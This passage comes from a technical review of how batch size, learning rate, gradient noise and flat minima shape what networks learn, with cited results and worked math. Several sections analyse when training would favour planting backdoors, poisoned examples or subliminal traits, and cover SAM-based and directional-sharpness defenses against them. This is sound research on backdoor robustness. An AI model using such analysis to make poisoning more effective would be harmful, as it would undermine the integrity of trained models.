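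(ps/h) × (1 − (1 − ηh)ᵀ).

With h = 0.01, η = 0.1 and the earlier 100,000 examples, the run at B = 10 gets essentially all the way to the balance point. The run at B = 100 gets 63% of the way, and would also get there given enough steps. Without curvature, the run at B = 10 would have moved ten times as far as the run at B = 100.

Curvature also changes the effect of noise. The weights keep fluctuating around the balance point with a spread of about σ√(η/(2hB)), so the ratio η/B, often called the SGD temperature, now determines how clearly the signal stands out. In the example, the average displacement is 1.4 times the spread at B = 10 and 3.0 times the spread at B = 100. Noise can therefore obscure an already learned signal, although lowering the learning rate at the end of a run reduces this effect. The model also leaves out implicit regularization, the possibility that noise steers training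 toward some solutions over others.

Gradient clipping, which shortens any batch gradient longer than a set limit, affects small batches more because their gradients are longer. If clipping acts at nearly every step and noise dominates, it divides the gradient by a length proportional to 1/√B, so SGD follows the square-root relation instead of the linear one. Clipping also weakens strong rare examples. Suppose a poisoned example has a gradient of length 50 and the limit is 1. At B = 1, clipping reduces that length to 1. At B = 32, averaging reduces the example's contribution to about 1.6, and clipping then reduces it to 1 if the clean gradients in the batch are negligible. The poisoned example therefore moves the weights equally far in both cases, whereas without clipping it would move them 32 times as far at B = 1.

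Behavior doesn't always change in proportion to the weights. A backdoor may have no visible effect until the weights have moved far enough to make the planted response the most likely one. If that threshold were 50η in the first example, about 94% of runs at B = 10 would cross it and practically none at B = 100 would, even though the ratio of movement to spread is the same at both batch sizes. If the threshold were 1η, nearly all runs would cross it at either batch size. A measured attack success rate can therefore exaggerate a difference in movement or hide it entirely.

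Repeated epochs break the assumption of independent draws, because the same examples return with much the same errors. A second pass adds movement but little new information, so the ratio of movement to spread stops growing as √(TB). Examples that the network already fits also produce smaller gradients. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, compared Adam and SGD on small language models, starting both from the same checkpoints. When the model made 80 passes over 10 million tokens, both optimizers brought the training loss close to zero, though SGD took longer. When it made one pass over a billion tokens, SGD ended with a higher loss than Adam. Differences caused by slow progress are thus likely to shrink in fine-tuning runs with many epochs and to persist in pretraining.

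### What a matched comparison has to hold fixed

If a run with small batches learns more of an unwanted behavior than a run with large batches, the cause could be gradient noise, or it could be that the small-batch run moved the weights farther. Experiments that poison a code-summarization model at several batch sizes face this ambiguity, as does any comparison that changes only the batch size.

Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, showed how much such choices had distorted earlier research on accuracy. They trained 168,160 models on 35 combinations of network, dataset and optimizer, and tuned the settings separately at each batch size. Small batches reached lower validation error when the number of epochs was fixed, and large batches did when the number of steps was fixed. On two simple image datasets, where the researchers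 could train almost until performance stopped improving, the differences between batch sizes were tiny. They found no evidence that large batches necessarily make a model worse.

When studying unwanted signals, it is normally better to compare batch sizes on equal data than on equal steps, because with equal steps the larger batch also trains on more poisoned examples. Shallue and colleagues point out that tuning the learning rate at one batch size and using a rule to set it at others favors the batch size used for tuning. In their experiments, the best learning rate did not reliably follow either the linear or the square-root rule, and it sometimes fell as the batch grew.

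Momentum, the averaging of gradients over successive steps, has to be tuned as well. With momentum γ, SGD eventually moves the weights by η/(1 − γ) times each gradient, so γ = 0.9 makes the effective learning rate ten times η. An earlier study found that the accuracy of a small image classifier declined at batch sizes above 16. Shallue and colleagues confirmed that plain SGD becomes less efficient above that size, but found that with a form of momentum this happens only above 256.

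With Adam, β₂ has to change too. To keep the half-life of the squared-gradient average constant in tokens, as Marek and colleagues did, the experimenter sets

new β₂ = (old β₂)^(new B / old B).

At β₂ = 0.95, a squared gradient loses half its weight after about 13.5 steps. This half-life is about 6,900 text sequences at B = 512 but fewer than 14 at B = 1. Keeping it at 6,900 sequences requires β₂ = 0.9999 at B = 1. An earlier study kept β₂ fixed and found that batches of 16 and 32 did worse than batches of 128 and 256. When Marek and colleagues repeated it with the adjusted β₂, the smaller batches no longer did worse. A study of backdoors or subliminal learning that keeps β₂ fixed across batch sizes could find a similarly false effect of batch size.

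The evidence is less clear for β₁, which controls the running average of the gradient itself. The rule from Malladi et al. changes β₁ along with β₂, but Marek et al. and Dang et al. both got good results with β₁ fixed. Tuning β₁ as well is the safest option.

Changing the batch size also changes some other settings unless the experimenter prevents it. Warmup and learning rate decay should cover the same number of examples in each run, not the same number of steps. Image networks often use batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activity using averages over a group of examples. Goyal and colleagues note that changing the size of this group changes the loss function itself, so they kept it at 32 images while the full batch grew. Runs should also be evaluated after equal amounts of data, because otherwise the run with more steps may be evaluated more often and have more chances to produce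 an unusually high or low result.

An effect of batch size measured under one optimizer may not carry over to another. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports that SGD trains language models as well as Adam on the same number of tokens if the batch is small enough and clipping and momentum are set well. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues tuned the learning rate and momentum at each batch size on text, images, DNA sequences and molecules. In most settings SGD reached the lower training loss with small batches and Adam with large ones, but the batch size at which Adam overtook SGD varied widely. Adam did better at every batch size for a language-model architecture trained on DNA, and SGD did better even at a batch size of 65,536 for one image network. Dang and colleagues found that the ranking of newer optimizers also changed with batch size.

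Even when learning rates are tuned for the main task, runs with different batch sizes may move different distances along the unwanted signal. To account for this, experimenters can train at several learning rates for each batch size, with several random seeds, and compare runs that reach the same main-task loss. Starting every run from a shared checkpoint, as Merrill and colleagues did when measuring the critical batch size, also removes differences from earlier training. If the small-batch run shows more of the unwanted behavior, and raising the large-batch run's learning rate closes the gap, the difference in distance moved is the likely cause. If the gap remains at equal loss across the whole range of learning rates, gradient noise becomes a more plausible explanation.

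## Does noisy training favor flat minima, and does flatness keep small signals out?

The most common explanation for why batch size might change what a network learns, even at equal loss, is that gradient noise steers training toward flat minima. A minimum is a set of weights from which no small change lowers the loss, and it is flat if small changes hardly raise the loss either. Researchers usually measure sharpness, the opposite of flatness, as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. They usually argue that networks at flat minima generalize, meaning that they do well on examples outside the training data. If networks that generalize well also leave out the oddities of their training data, small batches and high learning rates should protect against unwanted signals, but this last step has been tested the least.

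### Why flat minima should generalize

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima generalize because they take fewer bits to describe. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues explain that this is because the weights can be specified less precisely at a flat minimum than at a sharp one.

Suppose the loss along one weight rises as ½hx², where x is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature, and that a rise of 0.005 is acceptable. The weight can then be off by 0.1 at a flat minimum with h = 1, but by only 0.001 at a sharp minimum with h = 10,000. If the weight lies between −1 and 1, describing it to that precision takes about 3.3 bits at the flat minimum (10 possible values) and 10 bits at the sharp one (1,000 possible values). By the principle of minimum description length, statistical models that take fewer bits to describe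 generalize better.

This gives some reason to expect flat minima to leave out accidental details of the data, because storing exceptions takes bits. A backdoor takes few bits, though, because one short rule, "after this trigger, produce that response", covers all the poisoned documents, while a hundred wrongly labeled photographs may need a hundred separate exceptions. A preference for short descriptions would therefore probably work better against labeling errors than against a backdoor.

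### Sharper minima with large batches

Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training data (5,000 images for the two CIFAR datasets). They ran each setting from five random sets of starting weights until the loss stopped improving. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around the final weights for the highest loss, then expressed the increase as a percentage of one plus the original loss.

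| Network and dataset | Test accuracy, B = 256 | Test accuracy, B = 10% of data | Sharpness, B = 256 | Sharpness, B = 10% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
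| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

Training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so the large-batch networks had learned the training data. Their minima were about 9 to 220 times as sharp as those of the small-batch networks, though the loss rose steeply in only around 5% of directions.

Keskar and colleagues attribute the difference to noise pushing the weights out of sharp minima. They also trained networks with small batches for 100 epochs and started a large-batch run from the weights saved after each epoch. Runs started after only a few epochs still ended in sharp minima with no gain in accuracy, while those started later ended in flatter minima and were more accurate. This suggests that small batches matter mainly early in training. The experiment does not show whether the noise or the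 distance the weights moved explains the improvement, because the later runs started from weights that had already moved farther. In the main experiment, small-batch solutions lay 3 to 10 times as far from the starting weights as large-batch ones.

Another of their results weakens the link between sharpness and accuracy. When they trained the four CIFAR networks on randomly shifted, rotated and flipped images, large-batch training was more accurate than small-batch training on two networks and came within 1.6 percentage points of it on the other two. But the large-batch minima had sharpness values between 104 and 469, far above the small-batch values in the table.

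### How much of the gap comes from too few steps

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, traced the accuracy gap to the number of updates. They found that the distance from the starting weights grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a large-batch run with the same number of epochs stops closer to them. They compared batches of 4,096 images with batches of 128, or 256 for the Wide ResNet. Adding one correction at a time, they multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of batch sizes, computed batch normalization over groups of 128 images, and gave the large-batch run as many steps as the small-batch run.

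| Network and dataset | Small batch | Large batch | + higher learning rate | + small normalization groups | + equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

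The gap nearly disappears when both runs take the same number of steps, but the large-batch run then processes 16 or 32 times as many examples. When both runs process the same amount of data, a gap of 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points remains. Part of it may come from the weights moving too little, because Hoffer and colleagues used the square-root rule with SGD. They also tried linear scaling, but it worked less well on CIFAR-10.

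These results do not rule out a role for flat minima. Hoffer and colleagues suggest that flat minima take a great many steps to reach. Flatness would then result more from the weights traveling a long way than from the noise in each step.

### The penalties hidden in gradient descent

The learning rate has an effect on the path of training even without noise. If the weights moved downhill continuously, they would follow the gradient as it changed. Gradient descent instead keeps the same gradient for a whole step. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated the consequence. Over a time η, continuous movement changes the weights by approximately

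−η∇L + ½η²H∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the full training loss and H is the Hessian. A step of gradient descent changes them by −η∇L alone. Adding (η/4)|∇L|² to the loss makes up the difference. The gradient of |∇L|² is 2H∇L, so continuous movement on the new loss includes an extra −½η²H∇L, which cancels the second term above. Full-batch gradient descent therefore stays close to the continuous downhill path on the modified loss

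L + (η/4)|∇L|².

The added term is a gradient penalty. It steers training away from steep regions, more strongly at higher learning rates, and is called implicit regularization because it isn't written into the loss. The penalty is zero at every minimum, so it doesn't remove any of them, but it can change which one training reaches. Barrett and Dherin note that the penalty does not help the weights escape from a minimum. It therefore works differently from the noise in Keskar and colleagues' explanation.

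Barrett and Dherin illustrate the effect with a two-weight network that multiplies its input by a and then by b. With a single training example whose input and target are both 1, the loss is ½(1 − ab)², and every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum. The sharpness at a minimum is a² + b², which is 2 at a = b = 1 but about 16 at a = 4, b = 0.25. In their simulations of this kind of network, higher learning rates led to flatter minima, with smaller a² + b².

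Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the calculation to SGD with each example used once per epoch. Averaged over the possible batches and their order, and for a dataset much larger than a batch, the modified loss is

L + (η/4)|∇L|² + (η/4B) tr(Σ).

Here tr(Σ) is the total gradient variance, as in the gradient noise scale. The new term is a disagreement penalty, which is large where different examples push the weights in different directions. Its strength depends on η/B. The ratio of the disagreement penalty to the gradient penalty is tr(Σ)/(B|∇L|²), which is the simple noise scale divided by the batch size. The disagreement penalty is therefore the larger of the two when the batch size is smaller than the noise scale.

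Smith and colleagues tested this on an image network trained on CIFAR-10. When the learning rate was too low for good test accuracy, explicitly adding the penalty to the loss improved accuracy. The best penalty strength equaled the best learning rate for ordinary SGD. They also replaced each update with n smaller updates on the same batch, each with learning rate η/n. At a given η, this divides the penalty by n but leaves the SGD temperature η/B unchanged. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% at n = 1 to 88.8% at n = 16. For this network, the benefit of SGD therefore seems to come from the penalty rather than the random scatter of the weights.

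The formula is less reliable as a description of real training runs. It assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches per epoch is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. It also describes plain SGD, and *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) gives a separate analysis for Adam and RMSprop, so the formula should not be applied unchanged to a language model trained with AdamW.

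### Matching SGD without gradient noise

If small batches help because of the extra steps and these penalties, training without gradient noise should do as well once it has both. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 training images in every batch.

| Training | Steps | Validation accuracy |
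|---|---|---|
| SGD, B = 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Same, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Same, with a higher learning rate and a penalty on the gradients of groups of 128 images | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Same, with groups of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Longer training and clipping closed about nine tenths of the gap, and the explicit penalty closed nearly all the rest. Adding the same penalty to SGD had no significant effect, as expected if SGD already applies it implicitly. Adding two kinds of simple random noise to the original full-batch run gave accuracies of 61.41% and 79.25%, far below SGD's.

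All these runs also altered the images at random, which added a second source of randomness. Geiping and colleagues removed it by preparing ten altered copies of the dataset in advance. Full-batch training on these fixed copies reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD, so gradient noise is unnecessary for good accuracy on this task. But the explicit penalty still compares small groups of examples, so the experiment removes the randomness of small batches but keeps their pressure toward agreement. The experiment also took ten times as many passes through the data.

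### The edge of stability

The learning rate also limits sharpness directly. Along a direction with curvature h, a step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it. In the two-weight network, a learning rate of 0.5 sets the limit at 4, so gradient descent can settle at a = b = 1 but not at a = 4, b = 0.25. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that sharpness in full-batch training typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there or slightly above, a regime called the edge of stability, while the loss falls unevenly. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes an earlier proof that the third-order terms of the loss push sharpness back down near the limit. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) reviews theoretical work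 which finds that SGD with large steps can also settle stably only in sufficiently flat minima. A high learning rate can thus favor flat minima with or without gradient noise.

### Whether flatness predicts generalization

The two-weight network also illustrates the best-known objection to flatness. It returns its input unchanged both with a = b = 1 and with a = 4 and b = 0.25, but the second version is eight times as sharp. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that the same is possible in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. Training that avoids a sharp minimum may therefore only reach different weights for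 the same function, with any backdoor intact.

Newer measures avoid this problem by changing each weight in proportion to its size. Measured this way, both versions of the two-weight network have a sharpness of 2. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined such measures with measures of complexity, such as the size of the network's outputs. They tested whether a network that is both flatter and less complex than another also has a smaller gap between training and test loss. With suitable measures, this was true in most of the settings they tried. Classical sharpness, which is based on extremely small changes to the weights, sometimes failed, while measures based on larger changes often did much better.

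Other recent results are less favorable. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found that common regularization methods, including weight decay and altered training images, often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better generalization. *Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) shows that comparisons between training settings can be misleading. It mainly studies a different measure, the path norm, which is based on the products of weights along every route through the network. On small training sets, lowering Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from about 0.1 to 100,000 or more, while test error barely changed.

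Some methods seek flat minima deliberately. The best known is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which minimizes the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

minimize over θ the maximum of L(θ + ε) for |ε| ≤ ρ.

Each SAM update moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. For small ρ, the highest nearby loss is about L + ρ|∇L|, so SAM acts much like a gradient penalty. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found SAM improves generalization and makes networks more robust to wrong labels. SAM is much less effective when the uphill step uses the whole dataset instead of a small batch, which again suggests that agreement between examples matters more than flatness of the average loss.

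SAM's success does not prove that flatness is the reason. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks and proved that flatness implies generalization in some settings. In other settings, some of the flattest networks did not generalize. Methods that minimize sharpness failed to generalize in some of these settings, but in others they still found a network that did.

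### Rare signals and the disagreement penalty

A penalty on disagreement seems well suited to keeping out poisoned examples. In the earlier case of 10 poisoned examples in 10,000 (p = 0.001, s = 10), the poison adds p(1 − p)s², or about 0.1, to the variance in its direction. A weak signal with the same average push, spread evenly over all the examples, adds no variance.

However, a network can reduce disagreement by fitting the poisoned examples, because an example that it fits perfectly no longer pushes the weights. A simple model indicates when the penalty would favor this. Let x be the distance the weights have moved toward the planted behavior. Suppose each clean example has loss ½hx², so that it resists the movement, and each poisoned example has loss ½k(x − a)², which is lowest at x = a. The gradients are hx and k(x − a), and their variance across the dataset is

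p(1 − p) (ka + (h − k)x)².

If h is greater than k, the variance grows as x moves from zero toward a, so the penalty hinders learning of the planted behavior. The variance shrinks if h is smaller than k, and the penalty then helps the network learn it.

For a backdoor, h is probably close to zero, because clean examples do not contain the trigger and a new response to it hardly affects their loss. The disagreement penalty would then favor learning the backdoor. If a wrongly labeled photograph resembles many correctly labeled ones, fitting it would make the network worse on them, so h may be large enough for the penalty to discourage this. These are inferences from a model with one direction and quadratic losses, and Smith and colleagues did not train on poisoned data.

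Their analysis supports part of the reasoning. Smith and colleagues point out that if a network can fit every training example, the modified loss has the same global minima as the original. Geiping and colleagues note that the penalty is zero once every example's gradient is zero. The penalty therefore does not push a network that has fitted all its data, including the poisoned examples, to unlearn any of it. Networks pretrained on a single pass of text do not fit every example, so the penalty never disappears and its effect on a backdoor is harder to predict.

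The closest experimental evidence comes from SAM. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, trained image classifiers on poisoned data with and without SAM. They measured how much each neuron's activity changed when they added the trigger to a clean image. SAM increased the change in the neurons that reacted most to the trigger and sometimes reduced it in the others. A stronger backdoor makes poisoned examples easier to distinguish from clean ones, so they used SAM to find and remove the poisoned examples before the final training. They report an average gain of 34.38% in the share detected.

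This is evidence against the idea that seeking flat minima keeps backdoors out, but it is indirect evidence about batch size, because SAM is a separate method and neuron activity differs from attack success rate. SAM's effect also depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier defense that weakens the backdoor by fine-tuning a backdoored network with SAM on clean examples only.

Low average sharpness is also poor evidence that a network has no backdoor. Suppose a small change to the weights raises the loss on poisoned examples by 10 and leaves the loss on clean examples unchanged. If 0.1% of the examples are poisoned, the average loss rises by only 0.01, and the minimum looks flat. For such cases, Tan and colleagues propose a measure called directional sharpness, which disturbs the weights with a short series of SAM-style steps on small batches and records the sharpness after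 each one. They report that it flagged backdoored networks that test accuracy and ordinary sharpness had missed. Backdoored networks may therefore often be sharp on part of their data.

### Weak signals shared by every example

The disagreement penalty gives even less reason to expect protection against weak signals. If every number list in subliminal learning gave the student the same push toward the teacher's trait, the signal would add nothing to tr(Σ), and the penalty would not discourage learning it at any batch size. Real pushes vary, but the penalty would discourage the trait only if that variation grew as the student acquired the trait. The studies of implicit regularization did not measure whether it does. The gradient penalty need not help either, because a shared push makes the average gradient larger until the student has fitted the signal.

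The fewer-bits argument also favors keeping such a signal. If a preference takes 50 bits to store and saves 0.01 bits on each of 10,000 training examples, it shortens the combined description of the network and its data by 50 bits. This is also an inference, but it fits Feng and colleagues' finding that explicit regularization can amplify subliminal learning.

Shortcuts are harder to predict from these formulas. In Waterbirds, a network could reduce the disagreement between typical images and exceptions either by relying less on the background or by memorizing the exceptions. A high learning rate may affect which of these happens for reasons other than flatness.

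## Does a high learning rate favor shortcuts or weaker signals?

Image classifiers trained at a high learning rate usually rely less on shortcuts than those trained at a low one. According to most explanations, the high rate helps the network learn more of a weaker signal that it would otherwise neglect in favor of the shortcut. In the Waterbirds dataset, the shortcut is the background and the weaker signal is the bird, so learning more of the weaker signal improves the classifier. If the weaker signal is a teacher model's hidden preference, the same process could help the student model acquire that preference.

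### A planted patch

A network trained at a low learning rate is often more accurate at first than one trained at a high rate, but it falls behind once the developer lowers the high rate partway through the run. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, explain this by the order in which networks learn patterns.

Their theory considers data with two kinds of pattern. The first varies a lot between examples, so a network needs many examples to learn it, although a simple rule can fit it. The second is nearly the same wherever it appears, so it is easy to memorize, but only if the network's weights are precisely arranged. In their illustration, a fifth of the examples contain only the varied pattern, a fifth only the memorizable one, and the rest both.

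At a low learning rate, the network quickly learns the memorizable pattern. The examples that contain it then have a low loss and barely change the weights, so the network learns the varied pattern from only a fifth of the data. At a high learning rate, noise keeps disturbing the precise arrangement that memorization needs. The network therefore learns the varied pattern from all the examples that contain it, which make up four fifths of the data, and memorizes the other pattern after the learning rate falls. Li and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a two-layer network, using artificial noise in place of the gradient noise of small batches.

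They also added a patch of 7 by 7 pixels to CIFAR-10 images. The patch differed slightly from class to class, so it could be used to identify the class. Of the training images, 20% had no patch, 16% showed only the patch, and 64% showed both the original picture and the patch. The high-rate run started at a learning rate of 0.1 and dropped to 0.004 after 30 of its 60 epochs, while the low-rate run stayed at 0.004 throughout. A third run used the low rate but added random noise to the network's activations, mostly in the first 30 epochs.

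| Training | Accuracy on images without a patch | Accuracy on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| High learning rate, then low | 87.61% | 95.35% |
| Low learning rate | 69.89% | 92.83% |
| Low learning rate with added noise | 81.36% | 94.43% |

High learning rates also do better on ordinary CIFAR-10, so Li and colleagues ran controls without patches. With only the 10,000 clean images, the low rate reached 65% and the high rate 76%. With the full clean dataset, they reached 83% and 90%. On patched data, then, the low rate did little better than with the clean images alone, while the high rate did nearly as well as with the full clean dataset.

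The high learning rate only gave the network time to learn about the objects first, and the network memorized the patch once the rate dropped. The effect also depends on the patch's strength, which Li and colleagues had to tune because both networks would ignore the patch at some values and overfit to it at others. Adding noise closed about two thirds of the gap on clean images. This suggests that smaller batches might help too, but the study did not vary the batch size.

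### How oscillation helps a weak signal

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, describe a mechanism that doesn't require randomness. In their data, every example contains a weak signal, which is a short vector v multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). Most examples also contain a strong signal, a much longer vector u multiplied by the label, and the rest of each example is noise. They compare the weak signal to the shape of an object and the strong signal to its background. The strong signal never contradicts the label, but it is missing from a small fraction of examples. A network that has learned only the strong signal can only guess on those examples.

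A version with one neuron and one example, whose label is 1, is enough to follow the argument. Let a and b measure how much the network has learned of the strong and the weak signal. Its output is f = a² + b², and the loss is ½(f − 1)². One step of SGD then multiplies

a by 1 + 2η|u|²(1 − f), and b by 1 + 2η|v|²(1 − f).

At a low learning rate, a grows until the output is close to 1. The error 1 − f then disappears and both numbers stop changing. Suppose |u| = 2 and |v| = 0.4, so |v|² is 4% of |u|². By the time a has grown a hundredfold, b has grown by only about a fifth, and the network fits the example almost entirely with the strong signal.

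At a high learning rate, a overshoots. If 2η|u|² = 1.2, the output ends up alternating between about 0.53 and 1.30. The low output multiplies a by 1.56 at the next step and the high output multiplies it by 0.64, so a returns to where it was. The output falls short of the target by 0.47 but then exceeds it by only 0.30, because a is larger when the output is too high, and a smaller error is enough to undo its growth. The average error therefore stays positive, so b keeps growing. In this example, it grows by about 0.8% every two steps, or tenfold in about 600 steps, until the weak signal makes up a noticeable part of the output.

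Lu and colleagues proved that something similar happens in a network with m neurons for each class, trained on many noisy examples. If the learning rate η is at most m/(6|u|²), the network's response to the weak signal stays about as small as it was at the start. If η is between m/(4|u|²) and 2m/(5|u|²), the network learns the weak signal well enough to classify examples that contain no other signal. The second result depends on a large assumption, that on examples with the strong signal the output always misses the label by at least some fixed amount between 0.2 and 0.8. They do not prove that this oscillation occurs.

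With a single example, lasting oscillation actually requires η above m/(2|u|²), which follows from the stability limit of 2/η that defines the edge of stability. The paper's small experiment is consistent with this threshold, which is 1 for its setup of 16 examples, 8 neurons per class and |u| = 2. The network oscillated and learned the weak signal at η = 1.2, and did neither at η = 0.1. Both learning rates fall outside the theorem's range, which would have been 0.5 to 0.8 here, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but does not test the theorem.

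Li's and Lu's explanations imply different effects of batch size. If gradient noise delays memorization, as in Li's patch theory, a larger batch should weaken the effect. In Lu's explanation, the oscillation along the strong signal comes from the length of the steps, so it continues even when every batch contains the whole dataset.

### Learning rate thresholds for hidden directions

The learning rate can also change how much data a network needs to find a signal. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) studies data whose label depends on only one hidden direction in the d-dimensional input. At the start of training, the overlap q between a neuron's weights and that direction is only about 1/√d. The push toward the direction depends on q, so training begins very slowly.

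Suppose the label is z³ − 3z, where z is the input's position along the hidden direction. Plain SGD that uses each example once then gives a push proportional to q². Tsiolis and colleagues propose a variant that updates the output layer with a learning rate η and then updates the first layer on the same example. This adds a push proportional to ηq. At the start the two pushes are about 1/d and η/√d, so the added one is the larger as soon as η exceeds 1/√d. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of examples needed to find the direction is

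the smaller of d² and d/η².

With 10,000 dimensions, the network needs about 100 million examples at any η up to 0.01, a million at η = 0.1 and 10,000 at η = 1. A simulation with 50 dimensions showed the same two regimes. SGD that takes two steps in a row on each example has similar thresholds, but plain one-pass SGD has none, so the result does not carry over directly to ordinary pretraining. The theory applies to a hidden direction whether or not the developer wants the network to find it.

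### Experiments on image classifiers

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) provide the most systematic evidence in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. They trained networks on datasets with a built-in shortcut. In Colored MNIST, for example, each digit usually has its own color. The shortcut failed in 2.5% of the training images in Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, and in 10% of the examples in the other artificial datasets. For fully connected networks on the two hardest datasets, they raised this share to 25%. They also used Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of face photographs.

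Most networks trained with SGD at a constant learning rate, in batches of 100, until they classified every training image correctly. Barsbey and colleagues raised the learning rate until training failed or accuracy dropped sharply. They report the lowest and highest test accuracy across each range:

| Dataset (shortcut) | Network | Learning rates | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
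| Colored MNIST (color of the digit) | Fully connected | 0.001–0.5 | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.25 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001–0.1 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST (a second, brighter digit) | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.1 | 85.4% | 95.6% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001–0.1 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (type of distortion) | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.5 | 35.2% | 47.8% |
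| MNIST-CIFAR (a digit added to the photograph) | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.25 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA (hair color), worst group | Swin Transformer | 0.0000001–0.0001 | 40.9% | 48.2% |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, though the lowest and highest accuracies may not fall at the ends of the learning rate range. The gains tended to be larger in bigger networks. On Colored MNIST, the fully connected network gained about 3 percentage points and ResNet-50 gained 31. On MNIST-CIFAR, a fully connected network gained only 0.1. Waterbirds showed the same pattern as CelebA.

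Undertraining does not explain these differences. Even the low-rate networks fitted all their training images, and training them further, to a loss below 0.00001, hardly changed their test accuracy. The early part of training seems to matter most. Runs on ordinary CIFAR-10 that began at a learning rate of 0.1 and later dropped to 0.001 got nearly all of the benefit if the drop came after 1,000 steps. The learning rate also had this effect with Adam and with schedules that lower the rate over time.

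Barsbey and colleagues then varied other settings for ResNet-18, one at a time. The table gives the highest test accuracy they obtained by varying each setting. Focal loss gives more weight to difficult examples, and ASAM is a version of sharpness-aware minimization.

| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2% | 47.5% | 96.4% |
| Batch size | 90.3% | 46.2% | 96.6% |
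| Momentum | 91.2% | 46.4% | 95.7% |
| L1 penalty on the weights | 90.3% | 46.1% | 95.9% |
| L2 penalty on the weights | 89.7% | 47.1% | 97.1% |
| Focal loss | 91.8% | 40.4% | 95.9% |
| ASAM | 91.0% | 34.1% | 95.8% |
| High learning rate with L2 penalty | 94.3% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

A high learning rate did well on every dataset, but its advantage over the alternatives was small. Barsbey and colleagues recommend it mainly because it also made networks easier to compress and increased their use of the intended features.

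Changing the batch size worked almost as well. The batches apparently ranged from 100 images down to 3, and the lowest accuracies nearly match the low-learning-rate runs at a batch size of 100, so the gains probably came from the smaller batches. A smaller batch, a higher learning rate and stronger momentum all raise the effective learning rate per training example, so they may work in much the same way. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of gradient noise from the effect of how far the weights moved.

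### Confident errors on the exceptions

According to Barsbey and colleagues, a network learns the shortcut first at any learning rate, so at first it classifies the typical images correctly and gets the exceptions wrong. A high learning rate makes the weights grow quickly, and the network's scores for each class grow with them, so it becomes very confident in its mistakes.

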